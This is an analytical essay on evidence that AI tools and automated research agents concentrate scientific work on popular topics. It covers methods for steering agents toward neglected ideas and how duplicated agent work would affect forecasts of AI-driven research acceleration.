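Papers written with AI seem to differ from others. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. In both fields, the use of language models was associated with a larger share of papers that reported only significant results. In medicine, it was also associated with a wider range of knowledge at first and a narrower one later. A literature without failures is a poor guide to neglected ideas, because a model trained on it can't distinguish ideas that failed from ideas nobody tried. But to show that this affects later models, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the AI-assisted papers and one without,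 and compare their research ideas.

The best evidence on funding comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained confidential proposals that two large American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with the public summaries of all the grants these agencies awarded. They used word choice to estimate how much of each summary a language model had written or altered, then measured how much the project differed from what the same agency had funded the year before.

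When the same investigator used more AI, the project tended to be less distinctive. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. Wording alone does not explain this, since distinctiveness scores hardly changed when a model rewrote summaries from 2021. The same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no clear difference at the NSF.

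Investigators may use AI more for projects that were already conventional, so these figures don't show that AI made anyone more cautious. Academic grants also pay for only part of AI research, and nobody has published comparable figures on how AI companies divide their computing power.

Benchmarks may be the most important link for AI research, because agents do best when they have a score to improve. In 2000, an agent told to lower the error rate on handwritten digits would have had no reason to collect photographs. But a new benchmark can rescue a neglected idea, as ImageNet did for deep networks by rewarding what they did well.

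### Scientists who use AI

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which Nature published in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to study AI as a tool rather than as a subject of research. A language model trained to recognise papers that used AI methods identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

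Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who started using it in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records and never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing only 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. Most of the threefold gap in output probably arose because productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI, but an advantage of 10% to 25% is still a good reason to choose a topic where AI helps.

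To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding pᵢ and calculated the "knowledge extent" of a group of papers,

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where c is the average of the group's embeddings. This is the distance from the centre of the group to its most unusual paper. They drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not from each field, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. A single outlier determines each value of KE, but a measure based on entropy, which takes account of all the papers, also found the AI papers more concentrated.

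The 4.63% figure is the difference in topic coverage between papers that use AI and papers that don't, not a fall in the number of topics that science covers. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one does not remove any topics. Papers that use telescopes also cover fewer topics than papers that don't, yet telescopes did not narrow science. AI would narrow science only if scientists abandoned other topics to use it. The career rewards make that plausible, but Hao and colleagues did not track scientists from one topic to another.

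Hao and colleagues also report 22% less engagement between scientists, measured among papers that cite the same earlier work. Engagement is the share of pairs of these papers in which one cites the other. Ten papers form 45 pairs, for example, and if nine of those pairs were connected when the earlier work was an ordinary paper, about seven would be connected when it was a paper that used AI. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" that gather around popular problems without building on each other's work. But papers citing an AI paper also covered a range of topics 3.46% wider than those citing an ordinary one, as we would expect if people in many fields borrow the same method. Such people have less reason to cite one another.

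Hao and colleagues examined why AI is more common in some research topics than in others. Researchers used it more in topics with abundant data, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the period up to 2014 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's funding and the earlier impact of its papers had almost no connection with AI use. The study measured the abundance of data by how often a topic's papers mention words such as "data" and "dataset", so some of the correlation may arise because papers that use AI mention datasets more. The explanation is still plausible, because the most common AI methods in these papers included support vector machines and convolutional networks, which need examples to learn from. A shortage of data held neural networks back in the 1990s, and it may now be steering scientists away from questions on which little data exists.

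*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), which classified 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, also found that AI papers cluster. In most fields, the five most common topics made up about 20 percentage points more of the works that used AI than of the rest. This too is a comparison between groups, so it can't show what the same scientists would have studied without AI.

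Papers can be original even when they cluster around the same topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on citations and on two measures of novelty, including one for new combinations of existing knowledge. A thousand researchers could each apply AI to a popular problem in a new way, producing novel papers within a narrow field.

### Computer science has been narrowing for years

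Automated AI researchers will learn mostly from computer science, the field that Hao and colleagues left out. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million of its papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and counted how many papers each keyword appeared in that year. They then calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. For n keywords, ordered from the rarest to the most common, with xᵢ papers each, it is

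G = 2 Σ i xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1) / n.

If every keyword appears equally often, G is 0. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. In a field with only four keywords, G would be 0.26 if they appeared 5, 10, 14 and 21 times, and 0.33 if they appeared 4, 8, 14 and 24 times. The leading keyword's share would rise from 42% to 48%, which is a clear shift but not a near-total one.

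Lu and colleagues also found that 53.8% of 918,862 moves between areas of computer science ended in AI. Because they used only three areas (AI, systems and theory), up to half of all moves would have ended in AI even if moves into and out of it had balanced. In fact, there were at most 46 moves out of AI for every 54 into it, which is still a steady net loss for the other areas. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025.

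The Gini coefficient shows nothing unusual during the kernel era, when the field was neglecting the idea that later transformed it, because the formula uses only the counts, not the keywords they belong to. If neural networks started with 21 mentions and kernel methods with 5, and the two then swapped places, G would be 0.26 both before and after. The figures on researchers' moves wouldn't show the swap either, since both methods count as AI. A field can therefore look as diverse as ever while it neglects one important idea. G may also rise without such neglect, because people have found something that works.

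In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year and field, they drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and compared how often the two papers in each pair used each scientific term. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they share none. If both papers use the same number of terms, each equally often, and share a fraction f of them, the distance is √(1 − f).

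Topic diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. In health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases about licences, ethics approval and the like. Only computer science showed a large and steady fall, of 0.016 over the decade. This fall is large because random papers share very few terms to begin with. If the distance started at 0.98, the simple formula implies that the overlap grew from about 4% to 7%. Over the same period, "language model" rose from 970th to 28th among the field's most common terms.

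The fall in computer science was already under way in 2015 and slowed slightly after 2022. With only three years of data since then, Bekkerman and colleagues can't rule out that language models are starting to narrow research in some fields, particularly health. They also found no sudden change in 2017, when the rise in keyword concentration began, but they had only two earlier years for comparison. In both studies, computer science began narrowing well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

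### AI as a subject, a tool and a replacement

The turning point in the narrowing of computer science came in 2017, so it is very unlikely that AI research agents started it. People narrowed the field themselves as AI became a more attractive subject. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared the same year and turned out to be useful for far more than the translation tasks its inventors tested it on. Some of the concentration since then is surely deserved, but it is hard to say how much is research fashion without knowing how good the neglected alternatives are.

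Lu and colleagues go further and argue that each breakthrough draws so much attention that it uses up the variety of ideas the next one needs. They treat each noun in the papers as an idea. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and after the Transformer, then fell each time. This pattern fits their argument, but it would also appear if researchers named new things soon after a breakthrough and then spent several years working on them. They also count a noun only if at least ten papers use it in two successive years, so the most recent figures depend on papers that the database may not have recorded yet.

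The same study contains a hint that an AI tool can bring people back to neglected questions even if it never proposes any. In structural biology, the number of ideas in use grew much more than the number of new ideas after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Lu and colleagues think AlphaFold revived dormant topics by solving structures that other methods could not.

None of these studies shows what would happen if AI replaced the researchers. A biologist who uses a neural network to sort images still chooses the question, guided by her own training and stubbornness. An automated researcher would choose the question too, so the agents' tendency to converge would matter much more. But the neural network also ties the biologist to topics with plenty of data, whereas an automated researcher might be able to gather or generate the data it needs.

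People would probably change what they study in response. If agents can easily make routine improvements to the favoured approach, a person gains little by adding one more, and might do better working on something the agents ignore. In a field of 1,000 people where 95% work on the favoured approach, only 50 work on anything else. If a tenth of the other 950 switched to an alternative, that number would rise to 145. But people might equally stay to supervise the agents, and so keep working on the same popular ideas.

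## Ways to steer automated research towards neglected ideas

Agents mostly work on what their instructions tell them to, while people can ignore advice about what to study. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, changed the one or two sentences that set an agent's research area, and the topics of its questions shifted a great deal. Such changes help only if somebody knows which area to name. Asking for unusual ideas in general can make the ideas less diverse. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, an agent that kept revising product ideas to make them bolder greatly reduced the diversity of the set, whereas assigning different personas and practical constraints increased it. Several groups have therefore built more systematic ways to diversify research.

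### Searching where people are not looking

*Human-aware search* models what human researchers work on and looks for ideas they are likely to miss. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans of the University of Chicago proposed it in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021) and developed it in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023). They define a discovery as the first report that a known material has a certain property, for example that an existing drug treats a certain disease.

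Their program links every paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions, then takes random walks through these links. Each walk starts at a property and moves to a paper that mentions it, then to one of that paper's authors or materials, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on. If many walks reach a material, researchers who study the property will probably come across that material through reading or conversation, and may soon test it. For three energy-related properties, predictions made this way from papers published before 2001 were on average twice as accurate as those of a model that used only the papers' text. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the drugs the program picked entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of those picked by the text-only model.

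Sourati and Evans reversed the method to find what people will miss. They scored each candidate on its plausibility, judged from the language of earlier papers, and on its distance from the people studying the property. A setting, β, controls how the two scores are combined. Negative values favour candidates people are about to find, zero leaves distance out, and positive values favour candidates they are likely to overlook. As β rose, fewer of the picks appeared in later papers, and those that did usually took longer to do so. But theoretical estimates of the picks' merit, such as calculations of how well a compound turns heat into electricity, held up until β reached about 0.4. The most promising range was 0.2 to 0.3.

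These estimates come from accepted theory rather than experiments, so they would undervalue an idea that theory doesn't yet explain. Machine learning has no comparable theory for predicting which methods will work. β can also be set below zero, in which case the program helps its users publish what others were about to find. Axios' *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* (2023) quotes Evans asking, "Can we build more than a scoop machine?" Using the program this way would amplify research fashion.

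*The Alien Space of Science* applies the approach to AI research. Distance between people is of little use there, because machine-learning researchers publish so widely that two steps connect almost any pair of concepts. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues instead broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas and trained two small models. One scores whether a set of ideas would plausibly appear together in a paper (coherence), and the other scores how closely the set matches the past work of the best-placed authors (availability). They rank combinations by

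F = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both scores put on the same scale and β between 0 and 1.

To test the ranking, they built everything from papers published before 2025, took the top 10,000 of 1,143,135 three-idea combinations, and checked how many of them appeared in 2025 papers:

| Weight on unavailability (β) | Combinations that appeared in 2025 | Of these, never combined before |
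|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice (expected) | 21 | 12 |

A moderate weight gained 11 new combinations and lost 320 familiar ones. The test penalizes high values of β because an idea that no community is well placed to have is unlikely to appear within a year.

The method's proposals were also varied. Its 300 ideas were equivalent to about 225 entirely distinct ones, compared with 57 when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote each idea in a separate call. But Claude reached 198 when it wrote all 300 in one session and could see its earlier ideas, so most of the gain did not require the method. In a small comparison, human raters gave the method's ideas and those from Claude's separate calls the same average score for quality.

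An agent turned ten ideas from each set into experiments and reports. Two of Claude's ideas were about interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, but eight of the resulting reports were. None of the steered ideas drifted towards interpretability. Ten ideas per set is a very small sample, but the result suggests that agents can slip back to a popular topic while doing the research, and that starting far from it may help prevent this.

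The search takes little time, since the two models take a few hours to train and can then score more than three million combinations in under 15 minutes.

Human-aware search probably would not have rescued neural networks in 2000. It looks for ideas that nobody is likely to have, whereas many people had thought of neural networks but few wanted to work on them. The groups in Toronto, New York and Montreal were very well placed to propose them, so the availability model might have rated the idea as easy to reach. The 2026 version would also need a broader collection of papers, because combining ideas from the literature on language models produces more research on language models.

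### Archives that keep the best of each kind

Another approach is to stop different kinds of idea from competing with one another. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, in 2015. As *DéjàQ* (2026) explains, it works like this:

1. Choose some features that distinguish candidates, such as the type of method and the amount of data it needs, and use them to divide the possibilities into a grid of cells.
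2. Put a few starting candidates into their cells.
3. Pick a candidate from the archive and change it, for example by having a language model edit its code.
4. Test the new version and work out which cell it belongs to.
5. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the candidate already there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 3.

Suppose an archive in 2000 had one cell for kernel methods, with a score of 90, and another for neural networks, with a score of 80. A neural network that scored 82 would enter the archive because it beat the previous best in its cell, even though it would not have topped a leaderboard. The archive therefore keeps approaches that start slowly, but it doesn't ensure that they get much work. If it had 50 cells and picked each equally often, neural networks would get 2% of the attempts.

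Some systems also favor high scorers. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that picked them 70% of the time. With only 30 candidates per run, it still filled 15 to 20 cells, which was enough to stop it from repeatedly refining a single design. As a further safeguard, OpenEvolve, which *GAE* (2026) describes, splits its archive into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange candidates.

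*EliteReplay* (2026) compared an archive with plain repeated sampling, giving each method 72,000 attempts at the same 1,000 questions. Two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time with the archive and 45.5% without it. Because both had the same number of attempts, the extra variety came from the search method.

But someone has to choose the features, and this is difficult for ideas nobody has had yet. If the grid has no separate cell for a new kind of method, the method must still compete with the leader. An archive can also fill up without becoming broader. *QD-Rec* (2026) used an archive to generate recommendations. After the first 100 or so tests, the number of entries kept growing, but the average distance between them hardly changed.

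### Choosing a varied set of proposals

DivAlign, which Xu and colleagues released in July 2026, adds variety after the ideas exist. It builds a detailed profile of each researcher from their publications, generates five ideas for each, and scores how well every idea fits the person. It then picks one idea per researcher, always choosing the remaining idea with the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity,

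where similarity is measured against the closest idea already chosen. An idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 gets 0.66, so it loses to one with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.40, which gets 0.69.

Xu and colleagues tested DivAlign on 95 AI researchers. When each researcher received their best-fitting idea, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. DivAlign reduced this to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the fit. It needed only three calls per researcher to Claude Haiku, a small model. Using a stronger model to write the ideas made them slightly more alike.

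DivAlign appears to add variety while losing almost no fit, but a language model judged the fit and nobody carried out the ideas. DivAlign also penalises similarity to the other chosen ideas, not to popular research, so its selection could be varied and still leave out every neglected idea. It also depends on people having different backgrounds. A laboratory with thousands of identical agents would first have to give them different backgrounds, perhaps by having each agent read a different researcher's papers.

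### Shared records and changing teams

A shared record usually draws agents towards the leader, but it can also show them what the group has ignored. *Agora* describes a record that Nvidia researchers designed to do both. It ranks past contributions as starting points for new work using the formula

U = 100Q + C√(log(N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 100D / √(1 + ρ).

Q is the share of other candidates that a contribution beats, n is how many later contributions build on it, N is the total number of follow-up contributions in the project, and ρ is how many others have nearly the same description. C (15 by default) controls the reward for unexplored work, and D (0.5 by default) controls the reward for unusual work.

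Suppose a project has 1,000 follow-up contributions. If the top result has 100 of them building on it and 99 near-duplicates, its U is about 109. A unique result with no follow-ups gets 89 points before its performance counts, so it outranks the top result if it beats a fifth of the other candidates. After ten follow-ups that closely resemble it, it would have to beat 82% of the other candidates. The formula therefore helps an ignored idea get a first serious look, but doesn't do much to keep agents working on it for long.

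The Nvidia team tested Agora on the problem of setting the weights of a language model using 141 other models, without any training. Thirteen agents worked on it for nearly 12 days. The first 18 scored attempts produced about 98% of the total improvement, and then progress slowed. When more than a third of the work was concentrated on one group of similar ideas, the team switched on the recommendations and told eight of the agents to prefer neglected branches. Within hours, one agent found a use for a part of the model that the leading designs had left idle, and another used it to set a new record.

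The later gains were small. The error measure had already fallen from 3.39 to about 1.904, and it ended at 1.899. It is unclear how much the recommendations contributed, because the team changed the agents' instructions at the same time and did not run a comparison without the recommendations. The diagnosis of crowding also depended on how similar ideas were defined. With Agora's default definition, the largest group would have held only about 8% of the work.

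In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), agents propose research directions on a shared forum, criticise one another's proposals and form their own teams, one for each direction. Some agents look for untested possibilities while others run experiments, and all can read a list of dead ends. When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents discuss the results and may regroup.

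Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with a single agent at improving the training of a small language model. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. Starting from an already improved version, it found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent never proposed the first of these seven changes. Fixed teams did worse than teams that could regroup, and no better than agents working in isolation. AutoScientists involved more discussion and used more language-model tokens than the single agent, though the same order of magnitude.

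The rule for regrouping suits quick improvements better than neglected ideas. Each experiment took five minutes, so a team could give up on its direction after less than an hour of failures.

### Variety as insurance

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on variety in research agents in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They analysed 11,000 runs on 75 past machine-learning competitions, using 264,000 GPU hours. For each run, they measured the entropy of the model types that the agent planned to train in its first five ideas. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. But stronger language models also made more varied plans, so this correlation alone does not show that variety helped.

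They therefore ran a controlled test with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. Their instructions encouraged some agents to vary their ideas and told others to propose similar ones. The second group planned at most two types of model in 70% of the competitions, compared with 40% for the first group. The second group's share of attempts that won a medal was 6.9 percentage points lower with one agent framework and 8.4 points lower with another.

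About half of this loss came from two competitions, both on converting text into a standard form. The less varied agents kept trying to use the language model T5 and could not get it to work in time. The more varied agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try. If an agent has a 30% chance of being unable to implement any given approach, five versions of the same approach may all fail 30% of the time, while five unrelated approaches would all fail 0.24% of the time.

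This is a good reason to want variety, but it doesn't show that variety finds neglected ideas. Variety protects against failed implementations just as well if all five approaches are popular, and the most common ones in the study were standard tools such as convolutional networks and decision trees. This protection also becomes less valuable as agents get better at writing code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggest that variety may also help agents explore, but they could not test this properly because so many implementations failed.

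### Whether variety is worth the compute

Most unusual ideas are bad, so variety could waste computing power. The evidence is mixed. In *FML-bench* (2025), among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. A later study with the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 research tasks and found no significant association between the variety of their solutions and their final performance. Focused exploration and fast early progress were associated with better results. Agents that always built on the best result so far tended to do better on tasks where improvements were plentiful, while broader searches did better where improvements were rare.

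So a laboratory has little reason to spread its agents across different approaches while the popular one is still improving quickly. The case for variety is strongest once progress slows, as it did in the Agora run. But the popular approach may keep improving for many years, as kernel methods did, and nobody looks for neglected alternatives in the meantime.

Whether searching through neglected ideas is worthwhile also depends on who funds the search. Suppose an ordinary experiment is worth 1 unit, and a laboratory gives up 50 of them to test 50 neglected ideas once each. If one idea succeeds and is worth 200 units, the search produces four times the value given up. But if competitors copy the idea and the laboratory keeps only a fifth of the value, it gets 40 units for the 50 it gave up. A public funder that counts the benefit to everybody would still count all 200. If each idea needed ten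 experiments for a fair test, the search would mean giving up 500 units, and even the public funder should refuse.

A company in a race has another reason to prefer sure gains, because it may lose customers before an unusual idea succeeds. It can also let others take the risk. Google, for example, could wait to buy Hinton's company until AlexNet had proved the value of deep networks. These incentives are weaker for some companies. One that can keep a discovery secret retains more of the discovery's value, and one that is far behind may need an unusual idea to catch up.

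Public funders can be more patient than companies, as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research was when it began to support Hinton's group in 2004. But they are not always adventurous, and companies do pay for some of this work. The backers of AutoScientists include the US National Science Foundation, Google, Amazon and several drug companies. Tiptree, which sells research-discovery tools, funded *The Alien Space of Science*. Still, developing a method for finding unusual ideas is much cheaper for a company than giving those ideas computing power it could use for its next model.

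A public funder could pay for thousands of small experiments on neglected methods and publish the failures along with curves showing how each method improves with more data. It would struggle to pay for the largest training runs, but a company would risk less by funding one if public experiments had already shown that the method was catching up.

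## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress mostly count research labour, so they could overestimate progress if automated researchers repeat one another's work, or underestimate it if those researchers find good neglected ideas.

### How forecasts turn labour into progress

Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a company that fully automated AI research could soon run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve AI software, including training data as well as algorithms. Better software would make the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, so the next improvements would come sooner. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the gains from better software outweighed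 that difficulty, progress would keep accelerating on the same chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

Forecasts built on this loop produce large numbers. In most of the simulations behind METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated fully automated software research with 5% automation in other sectors. Their model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. One can doubt these figures and still expect a sizeable effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers would make hardly any difference.

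To work out how much a larger workforce would help, forecasters often borrow a formula that economists use for factories, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r).

- Y is the speed of software progress, with today's speed as 1.
- L is research labour, human and AI together, as a multiple of today's.
- K is experiment compute, also as a multiple of today's.
- a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute relative to labour.
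- r sets how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), and more labour always helps. When r is negative, each input limits what the other can do.

If a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and K = 1, compute stays at today's level. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32, so adding labour alone can't raise progress above 32 times today's speed.

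| Research labour (L) | Speed of progress (Y) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 15.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 |
| Unlimited | 32 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to r. Economists' estimates of r for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Those estimates put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to about 100.

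### What duplicated work would cost

Herding enters through L. Suppose that AI researchers duplicate so much of one another's work that 1,000 units of labour are worth only 100. The speed of progress then falls from about 10.4 to about 6.0. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured how much work a large AI workforce would duplicate. It also depends on r:

| r | Ceiling | Speed if all 1,000 units count | Speed if they are worth 100 |
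|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | 31.6 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Herding therefore matters most for forecasts in which research labour is the main driver of AI progress. If compute is the tighter limit, duplicated thinking makes little difference, because most of the extra labour would achieve little anyway.

Duplicated experiments waste compute as well as labour. If only a tenth of each goes into anything new, K is 0.1 and L is 100, and the speed is 1.04, so a workforce 1,000 times larger would barely outpace today's. This is an extreme case, because repeating an experiment can expose a mistake, and a laboratory short of compute would try to remove duplicates before running them. But it might not recognise them, since two agents can easily describe the same idea in different words.

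Some forecasts already account for duplicated work. Growth models often count L researchers as L^λ, with λ below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ = 2/3, 1,000 researchers count as 100. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes a parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour. But the right value for AI researchers is hard to choose, because the evidence comes from human researchers, and copies of one model may overlap much more.

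Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks that an exponent is the wrong way to represent constraints on parallel research, because it implies that enough researchers can produce progress at any speed. He instead proposes that, at any moment, the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results can support only a limited number of researchers, and any beyond that add nothing. With an exponent of λ = 2/3, going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 raises effective research input from 100 to 464, whereas with a limit of 100 researchers it stays at 100.

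The outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

To illustrate herding, Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with just Einstein and Bohr working on it than with a hundred copies of Einstein. He also thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. To find the current limit, he proposes giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time. The experiments described earlier used four, five or nine agents,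 far too few to settle this.

### Whether labour can stand in for compute

The Forethought note on compute bottlenecks argues that r is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher. The estimates from other industries come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, and forecasters have to extrapolate them to a factor of thousands. Those estimates count extra workers but not cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, businesses also reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, and a workforce of fast AI researchers might do so within weeks. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments, so the input assumed to be fixed would effectively grow.

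A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Forethought answers that laboratories can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, relative to the size of their largest runs, yet progress has not slowed. The note puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a gain, within a year and without new hardware, equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute.

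Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace this sort of judgement with data. They looked at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and research compute as the relative prices changed. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, adding more of one input alone can raise output only up to a ceiling.

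The answer depended on how they measured compute. Raw calculations have become much cheaper and companies have bought far more of them, which suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes, with σ at about 2.6. If compute is instead measured in experiments near the size of the largest models, it has become more expensive, yet companies have spent more on it. They would do that only if they could not manage without it, so σ comes out at about zero, and extra labour alone would do almost nothing. Much of the data on wages and research compute was guesswork, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

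Which of the two measures suits a neglected idea depends on how large a test the idea needs. Raw compute is the right measure if a small test would show the idea's promise, and labour can then do a lot. If only a large run would show it, large runs are the scarce input.

Someone still has to test untried ideas. A very good reasoner can choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them, but it can't deduce how an untried training method will behave from papers about other methods. Cunningham (2025) describes two extremes in a draft, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*. If the value of each idea were an independent random draw, AI would not help, because the only way to learn anything about an idea would be to test it. If good ideas follow a pattern, AI could learn the pattern and skip many tests. Popular areas have plenty of results to learn from, but neglected areas have few, and taste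 acquired elsewhere may not carry over, so an AI researcher may at first have little choice but to try things.

### Progress that depends on scale

Forethought's argument from past progress has a weakness. If new algorithms work better with more compute, progress may have continued because the largest training runs kept growing.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI made this case in February 2026. His best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' algorithms are not different enough to make that believable. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data. Another large part came from a few scale-dependent innovations.

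His main example compares long short-term memory, a network design from 1997, with the Transformer. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient when it used 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ calculations, and adding a later correction to the balance between model size and data, gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. This figure is very uncertain because the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

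If the gain grows as a power of compute, extending the trend to smaller runs implies that it disappears at roughly 10¹³ calculations. A fast workstation of the mid-1990s could do very roughly 100 million calculations a second, so it would have needed about a day for a run of that size and about four months for the run that showed a 6.3-fold advantage. If someone had invented the Transformer in 1995, a day of testing might have given them no reason to prefer it.

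Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found a similar pattern in the history of language models. He and his colleagues took a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and added three improvements that help at any scale. Together these gave the same gain as using 3.5 times as much compute. He estimates that advances whose benefits appear only with large amounts of compute, mainly the Transformer and its relatives, gave a gain equivalent to using 10 to 50 times as much compute, or more.

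One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew, although its value lies in running large models, and it did nothing for training in Josephson's own test. He relied on the literature to classify the large-compute advances and did not test them at several sizes himself.

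Josephson accepts that laboratories can learn from experiments smaller than their largest runs, but says that "small" now often means dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. He also notes that a shortage of compute did not stop DeepSeek. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on faster chips. Part of the saving came from a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the network for each input. Hinton and others had published the idea in 1991. DeepSeek's most effective methods still worked best at large scale.

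This makes Ho less confident of an explosion than he was, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a year, which Forethought puts at 10% to 40%. So the two sides disagree more about the reasons than about the probability. If most progress comes from data, the bottleneck may also be weaker, because AI workers could prepare better data without many huge training runs. But according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, whatever new approach replaces the Transformer will arrive without a body of examples for AI to learn from. AI researchers could generate the examples, and Forethought expects that effort to slow each step without stopping the acceleration.

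### Three readings of the kernel era

The forecasts come out differently depending on what kept neural networks waiting.

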